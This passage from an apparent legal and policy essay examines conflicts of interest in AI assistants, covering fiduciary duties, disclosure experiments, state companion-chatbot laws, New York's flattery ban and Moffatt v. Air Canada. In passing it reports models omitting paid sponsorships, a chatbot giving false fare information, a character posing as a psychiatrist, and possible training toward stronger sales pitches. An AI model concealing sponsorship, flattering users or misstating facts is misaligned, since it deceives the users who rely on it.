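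Lange responds with a narrower claim than Balkin's. The argument covers extended use of AI assistants rather than online platforms in general, and is meant to guide how companies organise themselves and to supplement regulation and competition policy. The narrower scope makes the duty easier to justify, because a user who confides in an assistant relies on it more than someone scrolling through a news feed relies on the platform. But it does little to resolve the structural conflict. An assistant funded by advertising has the same conflict as a social network, and Lange's rule might require the provider to change how it earns money.

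Another objection comes from Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who argued in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) that fiduciary duties are only default contract terms, the ones the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over them. On this view, a provider could replace the duties with other terms that users accept. Lange does not try to settle the dispute but holds that the duties go beyond what the parties actually agreed to.

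Even the contract view would give the woman with the café some protection. If she had bargained, she would be very unlikely to have agreed to secret payments from lenders. But she might well have accepted labelled ads in return for free use, as many people do. The contract view therefore supports a duty to disclose sponsorship more readily than a duty to refuse it.

### When disclosure backfires

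Disclosure is the usual lighter remedy. The adviser keeps the conflict but tells the client about it, and the client is supposed to discount the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other students who had inspected it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The researchers sometimes told estimators that their adviser would earn more from a high estimate.

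Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 without disclosure of the conflict and about $24 with it. To correct for the bias, estimators needed to subtract about $4 without disclosure and $8 with it. They discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not by enough, so they did worse and the advisers did better than without disclosure.

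Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate. They may expect their advice to be discounted and try to make up for it, or they may feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. A chatbot has no sense of entitlement, but training could teach it to compensate for being discounted. If users bought less after seeing a sponsorship label and the provider trained on sales, the model could learn to make a stronger pitch.

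In later experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Many users would probably worry less about insulting a chatbot than a person, though someone attached to a companion chatbot might worry just as much.

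Disclosure can also work by changing what advisers do. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and gave better advice as a result. This suggests that a disclosure rule for AI may help users most by discouraging providers from taking a lender's commission. Disclosure protects users only weakly once a provider has accepted the commission, as the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues suggested.

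### How companion laws sort systems

American states have concentrated on the companion role. By September 2026, twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then, and the others start in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Most add protections for minors. In these laws, "operator" generally means whoever offers the chatbot to the public, so OpenAI is both the operator and the provider of ChatGPT.

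The states define the systems they regulate in different ways, as the table shows.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Systems covered | Exemption for work tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Used only for customer service, productivity or similar work |
| New York Article 47 | In force since 5 November 2025 | Designed to simulate a human relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help |
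| Oregon SB 1546 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to New York's Article 47 | Operates solely for work such as customer service, education or financial services |
| Washington HB 2225 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Human-like and able to sustain a relationship | Business use only, without a lasting relationship that is likely to stir emotions |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Any public AI service that primarily simulates human conversation | Business and other narrow uses |
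| New York Article 48 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language | Customer service, efficiency or research, if it cannot answer on other topics |

California defines companion chatbots by what a system can do. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, exempts a bot "used only for" certain business and technical purposes. A general assistant that also consoles people is not used only for those purposes, so it probably counts as a companion chatbot. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that definitions of this kind may cover tutors and assistants whose main function is not companionship. In September 2026 California passed SB 1119, a further law on children's use that has the same definition. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, also expect SB 1119 to cover some general-purpose chatbots.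 Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

New York's older law is narrower. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), it covers a system only if it is designed to simulate a human relationship by doing all three things in the table. ChatGPT remembers users and discusses personal matters, but its provider could deny that it is designed to simulate a relationship, or could point to the exemption for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or research. Because that exemption explicitly refers to marketing, the conclusion Rijo (2026) draws from the two states' laws in *Explaining companion chatbot*, that function matters and the marketing label does not, fits California's law well but New York's less so. The same assistant could therefore be a companion in California and a work tool in New York. Since Manoli and colleagues found that a product's label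 does little to limit how people use it, marketing is a poor test of which users need protection.

Some newer laws barely distinguish between systems by role. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as the states with the broadest laws, which cover public conversational AI whether or not it was designed for companionship. Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut to this group. These laws would usually cover a general assistant.

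Even if SB 243 applied, it would do little to help the woman with the café. It entitles an adult to a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and to a referral to crisis services if she expresses suicidal thoughts. A person injured by a violation can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute does not require sound advice about a lease or forbid a recommendation that a lender has paid for.

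### New York's ban on flattery

New York's Article 48 comes much closer to addressing the conflicts between roles. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A chatbot may not engage in "flattery or sycophancy" with a minor, suggest that it has human emotions, or imply a personal or professional relationship (New York State Senate, 2026, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*). It also may not use personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

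The law aims to protect minors, but its restrictions apply to every user the operator has not verified as an adult. From January, a chatbot in New York may not flatter the woman with the café or use what she confided on Tuesday when she asks about lenders on Friday. She loses both protections once the operator verifies that she is an adult. A general assistant does not qualify for the exemption for efficiency and research tools, because that exemption covers only systems that cannot respond on other topics.

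The rule on memory could make advice worse as well as safer. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts, the chatbot may be barred from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, objects that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools, and that its vague wording raises free-speech concerns. Gluck told Levy that the wording does not make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

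Flattery illustrates that difficulty. Researchers disagree about what to compare a reply with when they measure flattery, and New York's law sets no standard. Telling a child that her essay is good could be flattery or an accurate assessment, and a cautious operator might train its model to praise nobody. Pulipaka and colleagues found that prompts against sycophancy made several models colder, which suggests that this risk is real.

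Congress has not set a common standard. As of August 2026, one federal chatbot bill had passed a chamber and two had passed committee, according to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### Therapy and professional titles

The adviser role has its own rules, mostly about what a system may claim to be. Several companion laws bar operators from letting a chatbot pose as a mental health professional. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight other state laws that cover only mental health chatbots. One of them, in Tennessee, took effect on 1 July 2026 and prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Colorado's companion law will extend such limits to other licensed professionals, such as dietitians and attorneys.

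According to Rijo, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, on 1 May 2026 over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

Some states go further and restrict AI therapy itself. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* groups Illinois, Nevada and Utah as states that prohibit AI from providing independent therapy. Utah fits this description least well, since its law sets conditions for mental health chatbots and the advertisements they carry, and those conditions would make little sense if the chatbots could not operate. Colorado passed a separate act on AI and psychotherapy in 2026. According to Colorado General Assembly documents, the version before enactment treated it as an unfair trade practice for an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs to imply that the system provides psychotherapy.

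Rules about titles don't cover most advice. They prohibit a chatbot from calling itself a therapist, but probably allow it to discuss a user's marriage every night if it claims no title. Nobody needs a licence to tell a friend that her café is a good idea, so these laws don't apply to the woman's main question. Tighter rules would also disadvantage people who cannot afford a professional.

### Undisclosed sponsorship

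Consumer law is better suited to the business role because it applies whatever a product is called. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which include statements and omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The commission's endorsement guides call for disclosing payments that customers would not expect and that would affect how they judge a recommendation. The commission has also told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones. The European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices specifically ban search results that hide payment for a higher ranking.

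A chatbot that recommends a lender without mentioning the lender's payment looks like a strong case of deception under these principles, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. Wu and colleagues found that most models left out the sponsorship without being told to, which should worry any business that deploys them. A company can usually satisfy these rules by disclosing the payment, but the experiments on disclosure show that this may help users very little.

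Utah goes beyond requiring disclosure for mental health chatbots. The chatbot must clearly identify any advertisement, and its supplier may not use what the user types to decide whether to show one, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). Unlike OpenAI's voluntary policy against ads in conversations that show distress, Utah's rule is legally binding and doesn't depend on detecting distress. The rule might not protect someone who confides in a general assistant, because the assistant may not count as a mental health chatbot.

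States can also use their general consumer laws against a provider. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The case could show how far laws written for ordinary products apply to a system that users also confide in.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A business can also be liable when its chatbot gives a customer false information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

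Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

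The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would easily apply to similar cases. If the bank's chatbot told the woman that she could repay her loan early without a fee, but her contract included one, she would have much the same complaint as Moffatt. The bank might still be liable even if the correct fee appeared elsewhere on its website.

Her complaint would be weaker if the chatbot had called the café a brave idea. Moffatt relied on a false statement about the airline's own rules, whereas praise for a business plan is closer to an opinion, and the café might fail for reasons nobody foresaw. A sponsored loan would be even harder to challenge on this ground if the chatbot described it accurately. She would have to rely on the rules about undisclosed payments or, if the chatbot had named its sponsor, on a duty of loyalty like the one Lange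 proposes.
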